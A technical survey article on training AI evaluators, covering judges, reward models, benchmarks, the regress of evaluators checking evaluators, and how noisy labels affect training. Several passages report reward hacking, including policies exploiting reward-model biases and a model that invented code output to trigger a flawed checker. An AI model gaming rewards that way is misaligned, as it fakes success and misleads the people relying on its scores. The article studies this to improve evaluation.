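# Training AI evaluators: reward design and the meta-evaluator problem

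## What AI evaluators are and how they are trained

An AI evaluator is a model that assesses the output of other AI models. Almost all evaluators today are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and they mostly assess text, such as answers to questions, computer code, and mathematical proofs. Developers use them because human assessment is slow and expensive, and because people working under time pressure make mistakes on hard material. But evaluators also need training, and rewarding one for judging correctly seems to require another evaluator to decide whether it did. Much of the research on training evaluators is about ways to avoid this problem.

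### One judging task, four kinds of evaluator

Suppose a user asks how long a train journey takes if it starts at 9:50 and ends at 13:15. Answer A counts three hours to 12:50, adds 25 minutes, and gives 3 hours 25 minutes. Answer B subtracts 9.50 from 13.15, gets 3.65, treats this as 3 hours 65 minutes, and gives 4 hours 5 minutes. A language model receives the question, both answers, and an instruction to pick the better one. It might output: "Answer B subtracts clock times as if an hour had 100 minutes. Counting forward gives 3 hours 25 minutes, as in Answer A. Better answer: A."

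The final choice is the verdict, the sentences before it are the rationale, and the two together are a judgement. An evaluator that works this way is called a judge ("LLM-as-a-judge" in most papers). There are other kinds of evaluator. A verifier decides whether a single piece of work is correct, so it would pass Answer A and fail Answer B. A critic mainly explains what went wrong and how to fix it. In this case, it would point out that an hour has 60 minutes and the subtraction has to borrow 60. A reward model produces a score that is used as the reward in training another model. It might give Answer A 2.1 and Answer B −1.4, without any explanation.

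*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers build a classic reward model. They copy an ordinary language model and replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model on pairs of answers that people have compared, until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number.

The four names describe roles, and one model can fill several. A reward model acts as a verifier when its score decides which solution to accept, and a judge acts as a reward model when its verdicts are used in training. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two lines of work as gradually converging.

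The judge in the train example is pairwise, meaning that it compares two answers and chooses one. A pointwise evaluator scores one answer at a time. In *J1* (2025), a project at Meta, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues trained judges of both types on the same data. Their pairwise judge outputs A or B, and their pointwise judge outputs a score from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. Comparing two answers directly makes small differences easier to detect. Pointwise scores are more convenient for ranking a large batch, but two answers can tie.

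Arithmetic settles the train question, but not an example in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), where a judge compares two descriptions of how technology has changed work. The judge writes that both follow the instruction, notes that B goes into more depth, and picks B. The judgement is sensible, but there is no answer key to check it against.

### Where evaluators are used

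The most important use of AI evaluators is in training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces an answer, an evaluator scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the first ChatGPT, people compare a limited number of answers, developers train a reward model on those comparisons, and the reward model then scores the policy's answers.

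After training, evaluators can also pick which of a model's several answers to keep (best-of-N sampling). They also grade answers to benchmark questions. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four leading models graded 23 models' answers to 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judges. Each grader cost four to six dollars per model graded. The four graders produced almost identical rankings. Two of them were also among the 23 models and ranked near the top.

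The effect of an evaluator's mistakes depends on how the evaluator is used. On a benchmark, they distort the ranking. In best-of-N sampling, they can lead the evaluator to pick a bad answer, and a larger pool of answers can make this worse because it is more likely to contain one the evaluator overrates. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports this on programming problems, where many reward models began to pick worse programs once the pool grew past a certain size. In training, the mistakes affect what another model learns. If a reward model overrates long answers, the policy learns to write long answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

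Frick and colleagues also measured how much the choice of reward model affects the finished policy. They had one base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models scored the answers, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the base model on each reward model's preferences. They then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, and collected 12,190 votes. The base model was rated 1178, on a scale similar to the one used in chess, and the best copy 1216. Four of the nine copies scored between 1172 and 1176, within the margin of error of the base model's rating. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated copy, while one with 8 billion produced the second best.

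All nine reward models had been chosen partly because they did well on an existing benchmark, so a high benchmark score does not guarantee a useful reward. In the same data, a reward model's results on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the outcome better than its average did. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because a policy can exploit any weak spot during training. This seems plausible given how reward hacking works generally, though nine models are a small sample.

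### Three ways to train a judge

A general-purpose language model can act as a judge when given a suitable prompt, but training usually improves it. The training data consists of questions with answers and, for each item, a reference verdict, which training treats as correct. People readily record which answer they prefer, but Wang and colleagues point out that written critiques are expensive to collect, so human datasets typically contain only verdicts. Developers therefore have a model write the rationales.

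In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers gather good judgements and train the model to imitate them. Commonly, a stronger "teacher" model writes several judgements of the same item, and the developers discard those whose verdict differs from the reference verdict, which is a form of rejection sampling. For the train question, they keep only the judgements that end in A. The trainee therefore never sees a bad judgement labelled as bad, a limitation that *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of the field, also describes.

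Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also trains on the rejected judgements. Developers pair a judgement whose verdict matches the reference with one whose verdict doesn't, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second. The method is called "direct" because it skips the separate reward model. Wang and colleagues sampled 20 judgements per item from their teacher model and sorted them by whether the verdict matched the reference. These pairs made up about 70% of their 680,000 training examples. Papers also use the term "preference pairs" for the data that trains a classic reward model, but those are pairs of answers to the same question, whereas these are pairs of judgements on the same item.

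In reinforcement learning, the judge is the policy being trained. It writes judgements, a program compares each verdict with the reference verdict, and the algorithm makes the rewarded judgements more likely. Whitehouse and colleagues had their judge write five judgements for every training prompt. In the basic version, a correct verdict earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and the algorithm compared each judgement's reward with the average for its group. DPO normally uses a fixed dataset that developers prepare in advance, whereas reinforcement learning draws new judgements from the judge throughout training, so it acts on the judge's current mistakes.

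In their basic forms, all three methods sort judgements by their verdicts, so a judgement that reaches the reference verdict through faulty arithmetic counts as good. The reference verdict has to come from outside these methods.

### How researchers measure judges

Evaluators are usually measured by their agreement with reference verdicts. For a pairwise judge, this is the share of pairs in which it picks the answer marked as better, and guessing gets half of them right. For a judge that gives scores, researchers compute the correlation between its scores and the reference scores. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, had three legal experts grade answers to at least a tenth of its questions, then chose the judge from three candidate models by whose scores followed the experts' most closely.

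A plain accuracy figure can hide position bias, a judge's tendency to change its verdict when the two answers swap places. In an extreme case, Tan and colleagues found that a small model, Mistral-7B, given a bare prompt, chose the first answer in 624 of 700 trials. Stricter tests therefore present each pair in both orders and give credit only if the judge is right both times. On the JudgeBench pairs, Whitehouse and colleagues found that an untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other, but right in both orders on only 32.3% of pairs. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25% on such a test, so a score of 40% may still reflect some skill.

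Pointwise evaluators avoid sensitivity to answer order because they score each answer separately. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) compared evaluators of about 8 billion parameters and found that a pairwise judge changed its choice on about 22% of items when the order changed, while a reward model did so on 0.2%. The drawback of pointwise evaluators is that they can give two answers the same score. In tests by Whitehouse and colleagues, the small pointwise judge tied on 8% of JudgeBench pairs, but it still beat its pairwise counterpart on the strict measure, 57.7% to 42.0%. At 70 billion parameters, both types scored 60.0% on that benchmark.

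Position bias is the easiest to test for. Silva and colleagues also list preferences for long answers and for text from models similar to the judge.

Three benchmarks recur throughout research on trained judges: RewardBench, JudgeBench and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Frick and colleagues built PPE alongside their training experiment. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench.

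| Benchmark | What it contains | Source of the reference verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs: chat, hard chat, safety, reasoning | Existing datasets and new pairs, with human checks |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts in six domains, mostly one good answer against three bad ones | Programs, people or other models, depending on the domain |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs: 154 knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics, 42 coding | Answer keys and program tests |
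| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs of chatbot answers | Votes by 6,120 people |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each | Automatic checks of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following tasks |

The hard chat section of RewardBench includes polished answers to a slightly different question from the one the user asked. The reasoning section pairs working code with a buggy version, and correct mathematics solutions with faulty ones. Reward models have nearly reached the maximum score on the benchmark. Nandakishore measured 97.6% for one with 8 billion parameters. These high scores may partly reflect familiarity with the data, since Tan and colleagues note that developers often train reward models on a dataset from which RewardBench takes its mathematics items.

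The same reward model scored 87.6% on RewardBench 2, with one of the six domains left out. Part of this leading test for evaluators itself relies on AI evaluators, because Malik and colleagues used two language models to label answers to its factual questions. The models independently judged whether each answer was accurate, and the researchers kept the label only where both agreed, with spot checks by hand.

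JudgeBench avoids this by starting from questions with known answers. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, answer each question several times, and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer from GPT-4o, so style offers few clues to which is correct, and average length is almost identical (562 tokens, or word fragments, against 561). With a bare prompt, GPT-4o itself scored 50.9% under the both-orders rule. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 80.9%. Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the questions. Mathematics was easier to judge than to solve, and coding was harder, but overall each model was about as good at solving as at judging, so a judge of this sort adds little knowledge that the model did not already have as a solver.

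PPE has one half for human preference and one for correctness, and later papers usually report them separately. The 70-billion-parameter J1 judge scored 66.3% on preference and 72.9% on correctness. On preference, even the best entry that Frick and colleagues tested, an ensemble of judges, agreed with the human vote only 68.6% of the time. The voters account for some of that shortfall. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on older human preference datasets at 60 to 70%, because the labellers disagreed with one another.

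## Why rewarding a judge seems to require another judge

All three ways of training a judge rely on reference verdicts, and for many tasks nobody has any. The obvious remedy is to have something check the judge's verdicts, but checking a verdict is itself a judging task. Spelled out, the problem has four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each judgement that the judge writes.
2. The score has to track whether the judgement is right. Otherwise training rewards something else.
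3. Finding out whether a judgement is right is itself an evaluation.
4. Whatever carries out that evaluation must be trustworthy on the case at hand, and if it is a learned model, it needed training too.

Premise 4 leads back to premise 1, with the checker now in the judge's place. It seems that the chain of evaluators must either continue forever, form a circle (as when one model grades its own judgements), or stop at an evaluator that developers trust without checking. Philosophers call this pattern the Münchhausen trilemma, which applies to the justification of any belief.

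A meta-evaluator is a person, program or model that assesses judgements. Silva and colleagues call the model version a meta-judge, or "judge of judges". It reads the question, the answers and the judge's evaluation, and looks for wrong scores, weak reasoning or bias. They conclude in their survey that stacking language models has limited value, because the models share similar biases and a meta-judge mostly checks whether a judgement is consistent, not whether it is true.

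Yin (2026) describes the regress as "Every judge needs a judge" in *Grading the Graders*, a conceptual paper on what verification can guarantee. Yin also explains that a different language model is a poor place to stop because it is external to the judge but not independent of it. Both produce text in the same way and tend to make related mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, provides some evidence for this. One of those studies found that nine leading judge models carried about as much independent information as two.

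Developers sometimes train a judge on another model's labels anyway. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), two models wrote candidate answers in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, a third model labelled the better answer in each of 98,327 pairs, and the developers trained a judge on those labels. They had not validated the judge against the preferences of people who speak these languages. When they used the judge to train a policy, the share of answers in the correct script fell from 98.6% to 24.5% on tasks that called for English. The fall may have causes other than bad labels, but without human verdicts it is hard to know how good the labels were.

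### Training without a reward

Premise 1 applies only to reinforcement learning, since SFT and DPO need no numerical reward. But both still need some way to decide which judgements are good. Silva and colleagues list three options for DPO: comparing each verdict with a known correct one, asking a meta-judge to rank the judgements, or treating the most common score among several judgements as correct. Any of these could also supply a reward for reinforcement learning. *JURIST* (2026) uses the same test results for both kinds of training. Its judge picks the best of several candidate programs, and running the programs on test cases shows whether it picked well. *JURIST* turns this result into a reward for reinforcement learning. For preference training, it uses the result to sort judgements into chosen and rejected, and also rejects badly formatted output.

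A more careful version of premise 1 is that training needs some signal that separates good judgements from bad ones. That signal can carry very little information. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that when the reward depends only on the verdict, every word of the rationale receives the same credit, including the words in which the judge chose what to look for. The reference verdict is then the only source of outside knowledge about which answer is better.

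### Verdicts fixed before training

Premise 3 is right that checking whether a judgement is correct is an evaluation, but this can be done before training starts and without a learned model. Once someone has solved the train question, a program can reward any number of judgements by checking whether they end in "A". Developers can also create cases where they already know the correct verdict, for example by deliberately putting an error into a good answer.

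The program's task is easier here than in most reinforcement learning because a pairwise verdict is just one of two letters. A checker of mathematical answers has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers rewritten in an equivalent form. Pairwise verdicts can be compared exactly, so a properly formatted verdict earns the wrong reward only if the reference verdict is wrong.

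Yin names three places where a chain of checkers can properly end: a program that settles a question by fixed rules, a definition, or a convention. An example of such a program is the kernel of a proof checker, the small core that decides whether each step of a formal proof is valid. Yin's example of a convention is the calibration of measuring instruments, where each instrument is compared with a better one until the chain reaches units that people have fixed by agreement. For judges, the nearest thing to a convention is a vote. If the goal is to predict which answer users prefer, their votes are the standard and a meta-evaluator has nothing further to discover, but if the goal is accuracy, votes are only evidence of which answer is correct.

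Even a program that checks answers perfectly leaves some evaluation to be done, because someone has to write the answer key or the tests. Language models are often better at applying a standard than at writing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that verification takes little effort only once the specification exists, and that any gaps in the specification become part of what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi report a case from software repair in which tests written by language models were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the known correct repair.

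Yin ran into a related issue with a system for solving mathematics problems. A language model split each problem into parts and selected what a checking program would check. The program passed all 42 of its tests, but over three runs the system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time. Yin traces the failures to the model, not the program, because the model sometimes gave the program the wrong subproblem.

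### Whether checking is easier than judging

Premise 4 would be much less convincing if checking work took less skill than doing it. A weaker evaluator could then supervise a stronger one, and each further evaluator in the chain would need less skill, until a person or a simple program could do the checking.

Some tasks are clearly easier to check than to solve. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts Sudoku, where filling in the grid can take a long search but checking a full grid is quick, with factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Checking is easier when it avoids a search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a reliable check can find a solution by testing candidates one after another, given enough time. For creative work, however, a check only approximates quality, so using it to select outputs raises their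 expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any of them is good.

Checking can also be harder than solving when a question has many correct answers, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains. If there is only one correct answer, anyone who can solve the question can check a response by comparing it with their own. If there are many, a solver needs to find only one, while a checker has to classify borderline cases. For example, a programmer can sort a list using a familiar method, but a checker has to assess any program submitted, however unusual. Many of the open-ended tasks for which developers want judges are like this.

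Results from difficult mathematics look more encouraging. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions step by step, and human annotators determined which steps were right. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This shows only that they did better than approving every step, because a model that approved everything would judge correctly exactly the share of steps it had written correctly.

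The regress depends on whether checking a judgement is easier than making it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. At the first stage, participants answered the questions. At the second, they read two earlier answers with their working, wrote a critique, and gave their own answer. At the third, they did the same after reading two answers and two critiques. On mathematics questions at the level of China's university entrance exam, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 82.5% and then to 90.6%, while the time per question stayed at about 15 minutes.

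Some of this gain comes from pooling more people's work. To control for this, Wen and colleagues also took majority votes among critiques, matched for total effort. The vote reached 86.6% in mathematics, four points below the critiques of critiques. On the other four sets, critiques of critiques beat the vote by 0 to 2.6 points, where one question out of 64 equals 1.6 points. So for people, a critique of a critique helps, but usually not much more than another critique would.

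Language models gained even less. Across several benchmarks, their critiques and critiques of critiques mostly failed to improve on their first answers. On harder questions, Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, largely went along with the earlier answers it read. It was right 98.4% of the time after reading two right answers, 1.1% after two wrong ones, and 55.5%, little better than chance, after one of each. Stronger models may do better, and developers can try to train a second model specifically to check judgements, which is called meta-verification. But they can't assume that a model is good at checking judgements just because checking sounds easier.

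### What the checker knows

A checker can also be reliable because it has information that the judge lacks. An examiner with a mark scheme can grade answers to questions they could not solve themselves. In *JURIST*, the judge is given only the candidate programs, while the reward procedure runs them and checks which ones pass. Better information can also help in domains where answers are harder to verify. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained medical policies with rubrics, or lists of grading criteria. The policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, when the rubric writers had reference answers, and 32.0 when they did not.

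This makes premise 4 less demanding, since the meta-evaluator no longer has to be more capable than the judge. But it still has to use the information properly, and a learned checker may not. Gupta and Joshi describe model-based verifiers as language models that compare a response with a reference, and cite experiments in which such verifiers approved a response that was only a colon.

### Labels for the training cases only

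A judge needs reference verdicts only for the items it trains on. It can then assess answers for which nobody has a verdict, which is the main reason to train one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned evaluator as putting human judgement into something that can be reused on new tasks, whereas an answer key puts it into the target attached to each task.

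So the chain can end at a finite set of known verdicts, provided that what the judge learns from them carries over to new cases. It might not carry over to essays and advice, which people also want judged, because known verdicts are most plentiful in mathematics and coding. It also might not carry over to stronger models, which the judge may later have to assess, because the verdicts concern answers from today's models. On this second risk, Gupta and Joshi cite a test of a verifier that worked without reference answers. It rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the model writing them became stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

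Premise 4 requires trustworthiness on the case at hand. Accuracy on known verdicts is good evidence of this for similar cases, but much weaker evidence for cases that differ in subject or difficulty.

### When some reference verdicts are wrong

If read strictly, premises 2 and 4 require a meta-evaluator that is always right. Training can tolerate some errors because it averages over many examples, but how many it can tolerate depends on the pattern of the errors.

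Suppose a judge trains on 100 pairs of answers, and 20 of the reference verdicts are wrong at random, meaning that nothing about a pair indicates whether its verdict is wrong. A judge that is always right still gets the highest average reward, 0.8, because it matches 80 of the references, while one that is always wrong gets 0.2.

Now suppose that the labellers judged correctly except when one answer was more than twice as long as the other. They then always chose the longer one, which was wrong in 20 of the 100 pairs. A judge that copies this habit matches every reference and earns 1.0, while a judge that is always right still earns 0.8. Training therefore pushes the judge towards the labellers' bias.

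| Judge | All references right | 20% wrong at random | 20% wrong, all favouring the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shares the length bias | 0.8 | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Testing the judges on held-out pairs with verdicts from the same labellers would not reveal the problem, because the biased judge would score 100% and the correct one 80%.

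Gupta and Joshi give the general formula for random errors. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that a wrong output earns the reward, and ρ⁻ the probability that a right one is denied it. The gap in average reward between right and wrong outputs is then

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

In the example both rates are 0.2, so J is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Learning is slower than with perfect labels but goes in the right direction. At an error rate of 50%, J is zero and the labels carry no information. Above that, training favours wrong verdicts. The length-biased labels in the example also have a J of 0.6, so developers cannot judge from an error rate alone whether their labels are safe to use.

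An error rate of 20% is realistic. Gupta and Joshi report that about a fifth of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a well-known dataset of human judgments of individual steps in mathematical reasoning.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the two patterns in controlled experiments. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or other features of the output. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimals, a task where they could always compute the true answer, and inserted errors into the checker. Moderate random errors and some systematic rejections of correct answers delayed learning but barely affected the final result. When the checker rejected everything written in English, one of the models learned to answer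 in Chinese.

Checkers that systematically accepted wrong answers did more damage. In one run, the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word, and its reasoning stayed mostly sound, but it stopped improving too early. In another run, the trigger word was "python", and the model learned to write code and invent its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6% for these two runs, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. A checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict the outcome. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it went worse.

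When Egashira and colleagues switched to the true checker for one training step in ten, models that would have stalled mostly recovered. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. This suggests that a small supply of trustworthy verdicts can help a lot in training a judge whose other labels are doubtful, although these experiments did not involve training a judge. A judge rewarded for matching verdicts could not exploit a trigger word in its rationale, because the reward program reads only the verdict. It could still exploit patterns in the answer pairs, such as length, order or style.

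A wrong reference verdict reverses the reward for every judgement on that item, unlike a checker that errs independently on each output. The closest experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions in a mathematics dataset. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a test set, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning, so tolerance of reversed rewards varies between models.

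*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) offers an explanation of why training can work despite so many wrong labels. It studies policies that solve mathematics problems with no answer key. The policy answers each problem 16 times, and every response that gives the most common answer earns the reward, even though that answer is often wrong. But each training step adds up the changes computed from a batch of problems, often hundreds, and applies the total to shared parameters. A problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that problem. If the changes from wrong labels point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, while the changes from correct labels share a direction and accumulate.

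For random errors, the mathematics is simple. If each reward is reversed with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one. At 20% the factor is 0.6, the same as J in the example above. The step is smaller but points the same way. Wilson and colleagues measured directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. On five models, the majority-vote update had an estimated similarity of about 1 to the update from true answers. They also reversed some of the true rewards on purpose, either at random or by a rule based on the length of the response:

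| Share of rewards reversed (approx.) | Similarity, reversed at random | Similarity, reversed by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

(Values above 1 reflect sampling error.) When three in ten rewards were reversed based on length, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction, even though most individual rewards were still right.

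Over a whole training run, an answer key worked better than majority voting. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the model's majority answer on 500 test problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with the answer key. The runs were short and used only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to judges. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is usually specific to that problem, which lets the errors cancel. But many known judge errors, such as preferring the longer answer or the first one, recur across items. Rewarding agreement among a judge's own verdicts would reinforce such a preference wherever it decides the majority, and a larger batch would not average it out.

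## Supervised training on judgements with known verdicts

The simplest way to use known verdicts is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a judge to imitate judgements that reached the reference verdict. Most of the effort goes into obtaining the verdicts, which come from human ratings, questions with checkable answers, or pairs of answers in which developers deliberately made one worse.

### Sources of reference verdicts

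FLAMe, a family of judges from Google, is an early large example of training on human ratings. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) gathered 5.3 million human judgements from published research, covering 102 tasks such as comparing chatbot answers and checking summaries against their sources. They left out datasets labelled by models and rewrote the rest in one format, with the human verdict as the target output. One item pairs a news article about the sale of a Henry Moore sculpture with a summary that mentions a concrete plinth. The target output is "No", because the article doesn't mention a plinth.

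Training on this collection raised PaLM-2-24B, a Google model, from 62.9% to 86.0% on RewardBench. Another 50 training steps on four sets of pairwise comparisons raised its score to 87.8% but lowered its score on a test of text continuations from 69.9% to 57.5%. Vu and colleagues had found in early experiments that RewardBench scores correlated only weakly with scores on their other tests, so a gain on RewardBench alone is limited evidence of a better judge.

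Human ratings go out of date because they concern the answers of older models. They also reflect the raters' taste. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) notes that the annotators of one popular dataset agreed with each other only 66% of the time. Experts agreed 94% of the time on pairs that Zeng and colleagues built so that only one answer followed the instruction.

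When a question has a checkable answer, developers can sample several answers from a model, compare each one with the answer key, and pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 20 answers per question from 12 models. The incorrect answers are mistakes that models really make, but the method only works for questions with an answer key.

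The remaining option is to add the flaw deliberately. Xu and colleagues used a program to insert a syntax error, an extra argument or a value of the wrong type into correct function calls, the structured requests that a model sends to other software. Ordinary prose is harder to damage with a program, so developers have a language model do it. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for an answer that looked good but was unhelpful or incorrect, it mostly wrote one that was either correct or obviously wrong. They had more success when they used a good answer to a slightly different instruction as the bad answer. They built part of LLMBar, a test for judges, this way and checked every pair of answers by hand.

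### How Self-Taught Evaluators works

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), a project at Meta, turned the altered instruction into a training method that needs no human preference labels. The train question from the first section can serve as an example.

1. The researchers took instructions that people had typed to a chatbot, had a language model sort them by category, and selected 20,582 that involved reasoning. Suppose one asks how long a train journey takes if it starts at 9:50 and ends at 13:15.
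2. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, answers the question: 3 hours 25 minutes.
3. Mixtral then writes a related but different question and answers that as well as it can. It might ask when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:50 and travels for 3 hours 15 minutes. The answer is 13:05.
4. Both answers go under the original question in random order, and the one written for the altered question counts as the worse. If the order puts "3 hours 25 minutes" first, the reference verdict is A.
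5. A model writes 15 judgements of the pair. Suppose 11 end in A and four in B. A program discards the four and keeps one of the 11 at random. If none had ended in A, it would drop the pair.
6. The researchers fine-tune Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the kept judgements, with equal numbers of A and B verdicts.
7. The resulting judge writes the judgements for the next round, and training starts again from the original Llama model.

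Mixtral wrote the judgements in the first round, and Llama began learning from its own judgements in the second. When Llama wrote both the answers and the judgements in the first round, the resulting judge scored 81.4% on RewardBench, compared with 83.9% when Mixtral wrote them.

The way each pair is made settles its verdict in advance, so nobody assesses a judgement. This answers premise 3 from the previous section, but it replaces the answer key with the assumption that a good answer to a different question is a bad answer to this one. The resulting items can be easy. In the train pair, the question asks for a duration and 13:05 is a time of day, so a judge can pick the right answer without doing any arithmetic.

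### Results on three tests

Wang and colleagues ran five rounds. They also trained the same model the same way on HelpSteer2, a dataset with about 10,000 human annotations.

| Judge | RewardBench | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, untrained | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Constructed pairs, 1 round | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
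| Constructed pairs, 5 rounds | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Human labels, 1 round | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Human labels, 4 rounds | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

(The 75.4 matches the benchmark's official score, which also counts a fifth section of older data. Averaged over these four sections, the untrained model scores about 76.)

Constructed pairs, which had no human verdicts, did about as well as 10,000 human annotations, which is remarkable. Human labels were ahead after one round each, but constructed pairs led by 1.3 points after several. They did better on the two chat sections and four points worse on reasoning. The usual comparison, 88.3% for constructed pairs against 85.6% for human labels, overstates this lead because the figure for human labels comes from a single round.

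The results were much less impressive on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with human votes on the answers. Agreement with the voters rose from 77.8% before training to 78.9% after five rounds, with ups and downs in between. One likely reason is that there was little room to improve. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that two people agreed on the better answer 81% of the time when neither called it a tie. A judge that predicts the majority view can agree with individual voters more often than they agree with each other, so 81% is not a strict ceiling. GPT-4 reached 85% in the same study, though that figure excludes pairs where its choice depended on the order of the answers.

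The other likely reason is that RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues assembled, resembles the training data. Of the benchmark's 456 Chat Hard items, 226 come from the parts of LLMBar where the losing answer was written for a similar but different prompt. Wang and colleagues built their training pairs in almost exactly this way, and Chat Hard improved more than any other section, by 25 points.

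But resemblance explains only part of the gain. Training on human labels also raised the Chat Hard score by 18 points, and one round of training on altered coding instructions, built in the same way, lowered it to 55.9%. The Safety score rose by 22 points, although its items mostly test whether a judge prefers a refusal when one is appropriate, which has no obvious connection to altered instructions.

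A third test, on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, gave a result in between. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. This is probably the fairest estimate of the improvement, because people gave the verdicts and nobody had built the answers to differ in a particular way. The judge still had some position bias, scoring 85.5% on RewardBench when the better answer always came first and 91.1% when it always came second.

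After training, agreement on MT-Bench rose by eight points for coding but fell by nearly four for roleplay and by one and a half for writing. This is only weak evidence that the training helped more with coding, because each category has just ten questions and the coding figure swung by several points between rounds. Still, the pattern is consistent with the method, which trained on reasoning instructions and used no information about which story or poem people would prefer.

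### Judges of images

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to vision-language models in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*. Their judge, built on Llama-3.2-11B, compares two answers to a question about an image. The same model writes the answers, alters them and judges them, so no stronger model is involved.

For open questions, such as requests for a caption, the model describes the image, then changes one or two details in a description while keeping its style and length. In one example, a busy downtown area with towers of 40 to 50 storeys becomes a quiet suburb with buildings of 10 to 15 storeys. For questions with short answers, the model answers 16 times. If at least five answers agree, the most common answer counts as better, and one chosen at random from the other answers counts as worse. This reference verdict is a guess, because the most common answer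 can be wrong.

Lin and colleagues kept a judgement only if the judge reached the correct verdict with the answers in both orders. The share of data that passed this filter rose from 19% at first to 43% by the fourth round. They also continued training from the previous round's judge, whereas Wang and colleagues restarted from the original model.

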